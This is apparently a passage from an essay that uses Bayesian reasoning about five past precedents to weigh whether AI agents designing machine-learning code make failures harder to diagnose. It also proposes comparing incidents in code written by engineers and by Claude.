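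An opaque design process makes diagnosis harder, most of all when several changes together cause a fault and each retraining run is expensive. Companies can limit this difficulty by requiring AI agents to introduce changes one at a time and keep a complete record of them.

### Five precedents or one

Even if the first premise were true of every past case, the cases might be weak evidence about the future, because they may share a cause. Suppose a past substitution had an 80% chance of making failures harder to foresee or fix if the worry about AI-led design is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. One bad case then doubles the odds that the worry is true. Five independent bad cases multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. If all five had a single cause, they count as one case and only double the odds.

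Nobody knows which description is right, so let c be the chance that the five cases share one cause:

factor = (c × 0.8 + (1 − c) × 0.8⁵) / (c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.4⁵)

The last column of the table applies to someone who gave the worry a 20% chance beforehand.

| Chance of a shared cause | Factor | Chance that the worry is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 89% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 66% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 41% |
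| 100% | 2 | 33% |

In image recognition, translation, chess, social media ranking and reward modelling, developers adopted neural networks trained by gradient descent, mostly within the same 15 years. All five cases could reflect one property of such networks, which would make them weak evidence about what happens when a machine writes code. Even a 10% chance of a shared cause removes most of the weight the cases would carry if they were independent, and the actual chance looks much higher.

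Some substitutions did no harm. On the same assumptions, a harmless outcome has a 20% chance if the worry is true and a 60% chance if it is false, so each one divides the odds of the worry being true by three. Three bad cases and two harmless ones, all independent, would multiply the odds by 8/9, leaving the worry slightly less likely than before. The published record probably overrepresents failures, since a surprising failure makes a better paper than an uneventful replacement.

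Architecture search and the search that found Lion are closer precedents, because in both cases a machine produced the design and people could read it. Better evidence could come from AI companies' own records. People still write some of Anthropic's code, so the company could randomly assign similar tasks to engineers and to Claude, then compare how often each group's code causes an incident, how long the cause takes to find, and how many of the fixes last.
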